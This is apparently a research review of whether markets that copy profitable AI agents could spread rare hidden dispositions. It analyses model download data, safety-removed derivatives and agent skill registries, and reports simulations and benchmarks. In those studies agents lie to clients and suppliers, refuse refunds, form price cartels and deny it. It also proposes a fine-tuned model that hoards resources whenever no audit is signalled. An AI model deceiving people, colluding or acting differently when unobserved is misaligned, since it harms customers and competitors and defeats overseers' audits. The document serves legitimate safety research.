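Downloads are a better measure for this hypothesis than derivatives, because the hypothesis concerns how many copies of each finished variant are running. Longpre and colleagues obtained the platform's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025, about 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, but old models still had implausibly high totals, partly because some downloads are automatic. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore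 based many of their comparisons on downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This also excludes older models that people still use.

Many downloaded models could not run an agent. In 2025, text generators accounted for about 20 percent of downloads among the most popular models, a smaller share than image generators. Download counts also exclude closed models, because customers use those through the developer's servers.

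Counting tokens served would measure actual use more closely. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, publishes rankings, but Longpre and colleagues judged them unreliable for this purpose. The rankings cover a limited selection of users and models, and they favour models that customers can't reach through another service.

The length of a generation is just as uncertain. Laufer and colleagues found some lineages nearly 40 steps deep, on a platform that has recorded creation dates only since March 2022. If such a lineage began after that date, each step took about a month on average. But the owners in the trading example copy finished agents, which they could do every week without anyone releasing a new model.

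### A few models receive most of the downloads

Downloads are very unevenly distributed. Of the 1.88 million models that Longpre and colleagues started with, more than half had fewer than 200 downloads each and together received 2.4 percent of all downloads. Almost half of all downloads went to 2,875 models (about 0.15 percent of all models) that had ranked among the weekly top 200.

The starting frequency therefore depends heavily on luck. Suppose that a random 1 in 10,000 models, or 188 models, carry a disposition. There is a 75 percent chance that none of them is among the 2,875 popular ones, in which case carriers would receive about 1 in 20,000 downloads on average. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, received 2.8 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If a model that popular carried the disposition, the starting frequency could be close to 1 in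 36. At s = 0.1, carriers would then reach half the population in 37 rounds, compared with 104 from a start of 1 in 20,000.

Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads before late 2022, then lost most of that share to individuals and online communities. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, took 14 percent of recent downloads.

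Much of the copying now goes through intermediaries. Three organisations that mostly convert other developers' models into convenient formats accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads in the latest year studied. Their members decide which models to convert, so a few people's choices affect a great many users. This is closer to the breeder scenario than one would expect from the number of models on the platform, though the organisations don't control what users do with the copies.

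### Turnover at the frontier

New models quickly overtake the most capable ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any later model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

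If every firm on the exchange switched to each new leading model and dropped its old fine-tunes, selection would have about seven weekly rounds between switches. Starting from 1 in 10,000, hoarders with s = 0.1 would only double their share in that time. With s = 0.5, they would reach 0.17 percent. To reach half the population before disappearing with the old models, they would need an s of about 2.7, which means leaving nearly four times as many copies as other agents every week.

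Real firms probably switch far less often, since a narrow lead on an index is a poor reason to rebuild a working agent. Firms that fine-tune open-weight models can't do the same with the parameters of a closed model that leads the index, and the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Wei and colleagues' results also suggest that developers keep using an established parent after newer derivatives appear. Seven weeks is therefore closer to a minimum than to the usual time available for a variant to spread.

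The same turnover can make a disposition common almost immediately. Suppose 40 percent of firms adopt a new base model within two months, and the model is better at trading but also hoards when unchecked. The share of agents that hoard when unchecked then rises from almost nothing to 40 percent without many rounds. This is a correlated response among whole base models, but it could easily be mistaken for shared unmasking unless someone tested saved copies of the earlier agents.

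Frequent replacement also creates more opportunities for a leading model to carry a hidden disposition. If each of 17 new leaders independently had a 5 percent chance of carrying a particular disposition, the chance that at least one carried it would be 58 percent. The 5 percent is illustrative, and successive models from one developer are not independent because they share data and methods. A leader that carried the disposition might also lose its place a few weeks later. Whether the disposition lasted would then depend on how many firms kept using the old model and whether its successor had inherited the trait.

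### Derivatives without safety training

Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, and other people publish derivatives with that training removed. Users who choose these derivatives select for a trait that the original developers select against. The trait is easy to find because makers often advertise it in the model's name. These derivatives show how a trait can spread when a minority of users wants it and can copy it freely, but they don't show how common hidden variation is.

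10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original derivatives of this kind on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies of them. With merged models and datasets, the total was 12,360 entries, equal to about 0.5 percent of the number of models on the platform. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study of criminal uses, identified 11,598 such models among some 700,000 language models, or 1.7 percent. The two studies used different search methods, and only the 2025 study restricted its comparison to language models. Both shares are far above the 1 in 10,000 assumed for hoarding.

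*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the number of new models of this kind rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs, which counted originals separately from copies, found about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when making them became much easier. In the population models, this second increase is a rise in the rate at which new carriers appear. It isn't evidence that carriers are copied more. The platform as a whole was also growing, so the counts alone don't show how fast the trait's share rose.

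Copying responds to demand. People repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, but made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies, and the largest takes requests from users. Calculating a selection coefficient would require the same figures for ordinary derivatives, which 10a Labs did not collect.

The download counts don't show whether safety-removed models spread more than others. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per safety-removed model, while the totals from Longpre and colleagues work out to about 2,600 per model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Longpre and colleagues removed repeated downloads and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* used the platform's own statistics. A few very popular models can also raise an average.

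Some of these derivatives end up in working software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend them, and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious. A language model classified the applications and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the percentage is rough. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new originals, and 10a Labs links it to easier installation. One family of models powers 30 percent of the applications, mainly because a popular catalogue offers it by default. If that family had another, unnoticed disposition, it would have spread to those applications too.

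The label is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. A survey by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that models of this kind complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests, so they still showed the supposedly missing trait about a quarter of the time.

These records suggest that demand from some users can keep a trait in circulation for years while the developers of each new base model train against it. They don't suggest that the trait is taking over. Hoarding would have to spread through agents' earnings rather than through user demand, and no public record links the earnings of deployed agents to the number of their copies.

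### Scaffolds and shared skills

OpenClaw, an open-source agent scaffold released in late 2025, keeps an agent's identity, tools and schedule in plain text files. Lahiri (2026), in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, points out that the agent can read and rewrite these files, so copies of them could pass on what it has learned. Users can connect OpenClaw to models from several developers, so a habit written into the files could survive a change of base model. Lahiri reports more than 240,000 stars on GitHub by early 2026, but a star is more like a bookmark and doesn't show that someone installed the program.

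OpenClaw users also share skills, which are written instructions that direct an agent to use tools for a task. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tracked ClawHub, the public registry for these skills. The registry grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June 2026, although the number of new listings peaked in March and had fallen sharply by May. The June listings had 62.3 million downloads. Half of the listings had 515 or fewer, while the top 10 percent received 47 percent of all downloads and the top 1 percent received 21 percent. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than active use.

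The registry checks these skills with three automated scanners, but passing all three is little assurance that a skill is harmless. Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners' verdicts with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 180 skills. The best scanner caught 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22 percent. The reviewers would have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills with complete records, and the reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not only malice.

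Of the skills listed in the registry in June, 97.5 percent were still there about three weeks later. Xiong and Zhang looked for features that predicted which listings would remain, including downloads, stars and number of versions, and found none that held across periods. Among older listings, the more popular ones were more likely to disappear. The registry data therefore give no stable estimate of what selection favours. Skills that are no longer listed may also keep running wherever people have installed them.

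Counts from different marketplaces are hard to combine. ClawHub publishes download counts, while skillsmp publishes stars. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 skills from the two marketplaces. Publishers in the sample averaged 1.7 listings on ClawHub and 4.1 on skillsmp, which means many skillsmp listings share an author and perhaps that author's habits.

The largest gap in these records is information about descent. The ClawHub data that Xiong and Zhang collected include owners and version counts but not the skill that each one was adapted from, so anyone can adapt another person's skill without leaving a link to it. Researchers could reconstruct some lineages by comparing texts, which takes less computation than comparing model weights, but only if they have the old files. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of published skills went offline and the registry stopped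 providing the text of comments. To trace a disposition through these scaffolds later, researchers would have to save copies before it becomes common.

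## Simulated markets in which agents are selected

Registries of models and skills record copies but not earnings, so they cannot show whether people copy profitable agents more often. In a simulated market, researchers set the payments and log every copy. Existing simulations show that selection among language-model agents works and can shift traits that nobody pays for. None has yet started with a rare, hidden disposition like the one the hypothesis describes.

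### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues published the cleanest of these experiments in October 2026. Each run has 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same problem, which is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance falls below zero, the program deletes it and picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random. Claude then writes a variation of that survivor's prompt for a new agent.

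Each of the three conditions had ten runs. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the second, wrong answers were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote cost 1 unit. The third, neutral condition had no money, and the program deleted two randomly chosen agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents.

| | Fines for wrong answers | Charge per token | Neutral |
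|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the leading lineage at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although that market did not reward accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy correlated with token use at 0.82. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off Claude's separate reasoning mode and given it no calculator, so an agent could only work through a long multiplication by writing out the steps. Selection for short answers favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", which left agents to guess. The fall in accuracy is the correlated response that Lande and Arnold's formula describes. The correlation was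 0.78 even in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from either market.

The agents could not have been scheming, in the sense of misleading anyone to win more money, because they had no way to learn what the market rewarded or that they could go bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts did not have this information either. All three conditions used the same original prompt and the same sets of questions, so even if an agent guessed that it was in an experiment, it could not have told from its first prompt which condition it was in. The difference between 94 and 10 percent must therefore come from which prompts the program deleted and copied.

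This is good evidence for one part of the hypothesis, that a market can spread an unwanted trait when no agent intends it and no customer asks for it. But the trait was neither rare nor hidden. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on writing out the steps, and anyone who checked the answers would have noticed the decline. They acknowledge that poor performers seem less likely to succeed where customers check the work.

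### Rewriting has a direction of its own

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points, about half as much, in the neutral condition, where nothing selected for it. This suggests that selection did not cause the whole rise. Claude seems to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, and elaborate prompts lead to more working. The neutral rise was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs, that is weak evidence against a real effect.

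The neutral condition rules out this drift as the cause of the collapse in the token market, because the drift went in the opposite direction. If the two effects add, selection lowered accuracy by 57 points in the token market (from 67 to 10) and raised it by only 27 in the accuracy market (from 67 to 94). Pilgrim and colleagues attribute these changes to selection, along with the fall in token use. They do not attribute the increase in token use in the accuracy market to selection, because token use there ended only slightly above the neutral level.

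This problem will recur wherever a language model produces the variants. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies how programs converge when a model rewrites them 300 times in a row and every valid change is accepted, without selection. In Price's equation, these are changes in transmission, and they could make hoarding more or less common regardless of how much it earned.

### The speed of a winning lineage

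Pilgrim and colleagues' records of descent allow a rough estimate of the selection coefficient, which they did not calculate. Each founding agent began as 1 of 20. In the token market, the descendants of the most successful founder made up 93 percent of the final population on average. The ratio of that lineage to all others therefore rose from 1/19 to about 13, a factor of 250 in 25 rounds, or roughly 25 percent per round. In the neutral condition, where no lineage had any advantage, the leading lineage still reached 32 percent of the population, which by the same calculation is growth of roughly 9 percent per round.

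Both figures are rough because they follow the lineage that ended up leading, which nobody could have identified in the first round. Chance alone makes some lineage lead in a population of 20. The standard theory of random copying predicts that about six founding lineages would survive 25 rounds of two replacements each, close to the 6.7 in the neutral runs. It also predicts that chance would take about 180 rounds to reduce the founding lineages to one. In eight of the ten token-market runs, only one was left within 25 rounds.

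In those eight runs, the lineage couldn't grow any more once it had the whole population, so the average of 93 percent may understate how fast it grew before then. On the other hand, the neutral condition probably understates the role of chance in the token market. Any agent could be a parent in the neutral condition, but only the five with the highest average lifetime profit could be parents in the token market, so an agent with a lucky start could remain a parent for several rounds.

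If the 9 percent is a fair allowance for chance, selection made the leading lineage grow by about 15 percent per round (1.25/1.09). At that rate, a trait that starts in 1 of 10,000 agents would need about 66 rounds to reach half the population. At the full 25 percent, it would need 41. Neither number is a forecast for a real market, but both lie within the range of the illustrative values used earlier, which is useful because there is little other evidence.

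The speed depends heavily on how often agents are replaced. At the start, an average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units per round and would have lasted about five rounds. In the accuracy market, an agent that is right 94 percent of the time makes 70 units per round, so bankruptcies became rare and copying nearly stopped as agents improved. In the token market, an agent that writes 160 tokens still loses 60 units per round, and about a tenth of the population continued to be replaced each round. The accuracy market's population was better adapted and so turned over more slowly, and its leading lineage reached only 47 percent. A profitable disposition could stall in the same way on the trading exchange once most firms are satisfied with their agents.

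The lineage data also do not show whether the winning variants existed at the start. A founder's descendants may have won because of its original prompt or because of a rewrite ten rounds later. Pilgrim and colleagues have published all the prompts, so someone could rerun each population's 20 founders many times and see whether the founder whose descendants won already wrote less than the others. This inexpensive test would separate standing variation from new variation.

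### Selection for and against cooperation

An earlier experiment shows the problem with leaving out a neutral condition. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), 12 agents played a game in which each could give part of its resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then saw the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. After ten generations, cooperation had generally risen among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fallen slightly among those built on GPT-4o.

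All these models are now old, and why they differed matters more than the difference itself, but the cause remains uncertain. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out. The same was true in two generations of the best GPT-4o run, and this gap points to selection. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that to rule out such a bias in new agents, they would need to compare them against a fixed background population. Their agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for it, which Pilgrim and colleagues' agents could not.

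The starting population also seemed to matter. First-generation Claude agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three runs where cooperation took hold, and 44 and 47 percent in the two where it did not. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation takes hold only above some threshold of initial generosity. Five runs are too few to establish this, but if they are right, generosity would be a trait that benefits agents only when it is already common.

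*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, in which 512 users each choose one of three recent models and tell it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. The strategies then play games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. After each generation, every user compares results with one random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. In groups of 64 players, 81 to 91 percent of users ended up with the selfish attitude, depending on the game. In groups of four, 44 to 82 percent did, probably because some of these groups consisted entirely of cooperators and did very well.

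The copying rule determines the speed of spread here. Users' results run from 0 to 1, and a user has a 52.5 percent chance of copying someone who did 0.1 better and a 47.5 percent chance of copying someone who did 0.1 worse. For a rare setup with a lead of 0.1, s is about 0.05, and even the largest possible lead would give only 0.46. Willis and colleagues say that they are describing where such populations end up, not how long a real one would take to get there. Their results also don't show the effect of starting frequency, because about 1.3 of the 512 users switch attitude at random in every generation, and over 2,000 generations this adds so many new selfish users that the original number hardly matters.

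In other simulations, selection favours cooperation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) let aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents compete in a repeated two-player game, with more successful players replacing less successful ones. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models and found that the earlier bias towards cooperation had persisted or grown in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. These results need not conflict with those of Willis and colleagues, because a player can retaliate against a single opponent who defects but not against a defector in an anonymous group of 64. Whether selection favours selfish agents may therefore depend on how many others each agent deals with and whether it can recognise them.

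### Near misses

None of these traits was hidden, and most were common from the start. Selfish agents had instructions to be selfish. Some other studies each come closer to the hypothesis in one respect.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a market to improve performance. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task, the winner pays the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward. The system makes altered copies of rich agents and removes bankrupt ones. On a set of financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5 percent, compared with 33.5 percent when rich agents were not copied. Developers therefore have a practical reason to build such markets, even if the markets also select for traits other than performance.

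Qi and colleagues also ran something close to an invasion test. They added one agent with access to every tool to a population of specialists with one tool each. The new agent's copies multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks, then fell back to a single agent for the rest of training, so its broader ability was not enough for it to take over. The same procedure would work for a hidden disposition, but the trait they tested was visible and harmless.

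*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines whether deceptive strategies win in the long run. It measures how much each of three types of agent earns against each of the others, then calculates how their shares of the population would change from equal thirds. Anyone with the table of payoffs could repeat the calculation with one type starting at 1 in 10,000, although it would still leave out chance and copying errors. Eicher tracks hidden harm directly, but in abstract beliefs rather than language models. A comparison without selection matters in those simulations too, because Eicher attributes most of the change without mutation to chance and starting conditions, and stronger selection barely altered the final share of deceptive beliefs.

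A harmful minority of agents can also change a population without being copied. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) places a few agents that always argue for dismissing security alerts among ordinary ones, and forecasts how far the others will follow. An experiment on selection has to exclude this influence between agents or measure it separately.

### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

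No study published by early October 2026 appears to start with a rare, hidden and harmful disposition and copy agents according to their success in a market, but the parts needed for such a study exist. Researchers could fine-tune an open-weight model to hoard simulated computing time whenever its prompt contains no sign of an audit, much as Dubiński and colleagues made models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. Putting the disposition in the weights is better than putting it in the prompt, where anyone could read it and rewriting might delete it. The simulation would copy the weights exactly and vary only the prompts. Later versions of the experiment could also retrain the copies. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which triggered misbehaviour survived several kinds of further training.

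A population of 20 is too small, because a single carrier makes up 5 percent of it. With 2,000 agents and 20 carriers, the starting frequency would be 1 percent. If s were 0.1 and the number of copies per agent followed a Poisson distribution, at least one of the 20 carriers would found a lasting lineage in about 98 percent of runs. Hoarders would make up half the population after about 48 rounds of selection. Ten runs of 60 rounds would take 1.2 million agent-rounds per condition, 240 times as many as in the arithmetic market. That is expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it.

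To estimate the chance that a disposition is lost early, researchers would need a separate series of runs that each start with one carrier. Most of these runs would be short, since researchers could stop each one when the lineage died out or reached, say, 50 agents.

For the first ten rounds of the main series, computing time would be plentiful and every agent would face audits. Then computing time would become scarcer and audits would become rare. At least five conditions seem necessary.

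| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Supply tightens and audits become rare | Whether hoarders spread, and how fast |
| Supply and audits stay as they were | Whether carriers hold steady while their disposition is hidden |
| Supply tightens, but the program shuffles profits among agents before it deletes and copies | How far chance and the copying rule can move the share of hoarders |
| Supply tightens in a population with no carriers | How much hoarding arises from rewriting or learning |
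| Supply tightens, and audits delete 5, 10 or 20 percent of hoarders per round | Whether removal stops the spread near the predicted threshold |

The shuffled condition would be a stricter control than random deletion, because it keeps the bankruptcies and the restriction to profitable parents but breaks the link between hoarding and income. The fourth condition may be the most informative, because if hoarding became just as common there, the original carriers would not have been needed.

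In every round, the researchers would record each agent's parent, profit and number of copies. They would also test samples of agents outside the market, with and without signs of an audit, to see how often copies keep the disposition and whether ordinary agents have picked it up. The program that chooses parents must not have access to any of these labels.

They would also need to know how the profit from hoarding changes as hoarders become common. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) has a usable design. It simulates a used-car market in which 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 sellers are deceptive, and measures the deceptive sellers' share of revenue. Three deceptive sellers together took less than 5 percent, and nine took 10 to 17 percent, so in both cases a deceptive seller earned far less than an honest one. A similar series for hoarding, run before the market opens, would give a value of s for each frequency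 of hoarders.

The researchers could use those values to publish a predicted curve in advance, then compare it with what happens. A match would be strong evidence that the odds rule applies to populations of agents. A curve fitted afterwards would be much weaker evidence, since some value of s will fit almost any rise. The prediction would still hold only for the payments the researchers had chosen, and they would have to measure separately how much hoarding or deception earns under less artificial conditions.

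## Experiments on whether deception and aggressive acquisition pay

A disposition spreads through a market only if its carriers earn more than other agents, unless chance or a linked trait spreads it. Several experiments measure how much language-model agents earn from deception and price-fixing, but few can be used to calculate s, because that requires agents that share a market and differ only in the disposition. If owners replace all their agents each round in proportion to earnings, s in such a comparison is the carriers' earnings divided by the other agents' earnings, minus 1. The values of s below assume this full replacement, and slower replacement would bring them closer to zero.

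### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, staged contests in which two agents bid for a client's contract. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say and is instructed to consider whether each one explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A separate GPT-4o auditor compares the bidders' statements with the facts.

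The experiment used 50 scenarios and six models. After a session, an agent read the result, reflected on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows each model before and after this revision, first with explicit permission to deceive and then with no mention of deception.

| Model | Wins, deception allowed | Sessions with a falsehood | Wins, deception not mentioned | Sessions with a falsehood |
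|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% to 56% | 94% to 98% | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 24% | 92% to 94% | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% to 30% | 94% to 96% | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% |
| GPT-5 | 8% to 46% | 98% to 96% | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 42% | 90% to 90% | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% to 46% | 94% to 98% | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% |

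Win rates rose at least fourfold. The share of sessions with a falsehood barely changed because it was above 80 percent from the start, but the agents lied more often within sessions. Where deception was allowed, the share of Qwen's turns containing a falsehood rose from 70 to 82 percent, and it rose for every other model too. This fits the claim that agents learn to win by lying more, but they may also have learned to write better bids.

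The starting win rates are oddly low. They come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal, and the two bidders' rates add up to far less than 100 percent, although the client's instructions require a winner every time. Qwen, for example, won 12 percent as the first bidder and 2 percent as the second. In debates over several turns, the rates do add up to 100 percent, so an average bidder wins half of them without revising anything. Some of the rise to 56 percent may therefore come from the change in contest format.

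Permission to deceive did not reliably raise win rates either. In single-proposal contests, it changed them by −2 to +4 percentage points. In the debates, Kimi beat Qwen 80 percent of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66 percent of the time when they allowed it. But both bidders apparently received the same permission, and any loss for Kimi was a gain for Qwen, so the debates can't show whether deception helps a bidder win.

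The best test of honesty used three models and ten scenarios. Ying and colleagues advised some agents to win by being the best option and not to lie, because "being caught will ruin your reputation", although the arena didn't track reputations. Gemini won every contract after this advice, but about 40 percent of turns still contained a falsehood. Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after revision without such advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

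The experiment also tested the revised instructions on nine unfamiliar scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won 67 percent after being advised to be honest.

Comparing Qwen's win rates before and after revision gives s = 3.7, but that measures the benefit of revising, since Qwen lied both before and after. The nine unfamiliar scenarios are a better test of deception, because Qwen won 100 percent of them with advice to deceive and 67 percent with advice to be honest. That gives s = 0.5, based on a difference of about three contracts. On the original ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract with the honest advice, so advice to deceive could not have had a positive s there.

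Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, this means that when nearly everyone uses the strategy, a rare alternative can't do better. Testing this would require putting a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones and following them over many rounds of copying. This experiment had a single revision and no copying, and nearly all the bidders were deceptive from the start. The client also couldn't check promises, which is the condition that most favours liars.

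### Models trained to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers, who chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version most readers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

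The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures even come from different models. In the table, both figures in each pair come from the same model, trained with the method that uses readers' comments. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

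| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Problem measured | Before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |
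| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |

Populist election messages and posts that encouraged harmful behaviour also became more common in both models. The results were less consistent when the simulated readers had demographic profiles instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation and populism still rose by nearly a fifth, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

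Human raters also preferred the trained Llama's product description, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. If each choice were a sale, the trained model would sell 28 percent more than the original, so s would be about 0.28 for the trained model as a whole.

Very little of that advantage can come from deception. Training added misrepresentation to about 3 in every 1,000 pitches. Even if each of those pitches turned a certain loss into a sale, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points by which the win rate rose. This conclusion would change only if the auditing model missed most of the misrepresentation. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media. Llama also gained on social media, although its disinformation declined.

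This looks more like a correlated response than direct selection for deception. The qualities that make a pitch attractive sometimes come with false claims, to a degree that depends on the model. An owner who copied the trained Llama for its sales would also copy its slightly higher rate of misrepresentation, but that rate would stay at 2.6 percent without further training.

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. A customer who received the case could complain or return it. The human raters read only descriptions, so the 56.2 percent does not account for returns or lost repeat business.

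### Sellers that share a strategy

The profits from price-fixing go to every seller in the market, including those that never agreed to it. This makes the selection coefficient (s) harder to measure for price-fixing than for a lie told by one seller.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products. Each could see the other's prices but not its costs or profits. After the agents traded in four markets, a language model read the records and rewrote a page of strategic advice that both agents used. Tian prohibited advice that would let them communicate secretly.

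The sellers charged more than the competitive price even without the advice. After three rewrites, their total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit was closer to what it would have been under a monopoly (p = 0.03). Prices were also steadier, and the pattern carried over to four new markets. Much of the final advice is ordinary commercial caution, such as pricing a little below the competitor and ending experiments that go badly, so it is debatable how much of the change counts as collusion.

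We can't estimate s from this, because both sellers always had the same advice. Measuring it would require a seller with the optimised advice to compete against one without it. s could well be negative, since a seller that keeps its price high loses customers to one that undercuts it. In that case, collusive advice might pay only where most sellers already follow it.

### A simulated year in the vending business

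In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave a language model a simulated vending machine to run, mainly to see whether it could stay coherent over a long task. A second version, from the testing company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year. It has adversarial suppliers and averages the score over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location and can write to one another. Each agent tries to end the year with as much money as possible.

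Some of their lies saved money. According to the website Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, although it was also buying elsewhere. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent, but Opus 4.6 placed only one more order there. It also refused refunds over alleged quality problems, and in its own review of the year, it estimated that this saved hundreds of dollars.

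Vending Times (2026) reports an average final balance of $11,182 for a later model, Claude Opus 5. If refusing refunds saved $300 of that balance, s would be about 0.03, assuming no customers stopped buying as a result. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different models, but it suggests that dishonesty can be easy to see in an agent's records and still add little to its income.

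Opus 4.6 also organised a price cartel in the Arena. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the model directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

Results for whole models don't show a consistent link between misconduct and profit. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour, but it earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, or Opus 4.8 may have been easier for hostile suppliers to exploit. Its successor in these tests, Claude Fable 5, resumed the deception, falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing when competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed cartels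 in 9 of 12 runs in other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, says that Fable 5 underperformed.

An honest model has also won, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results.

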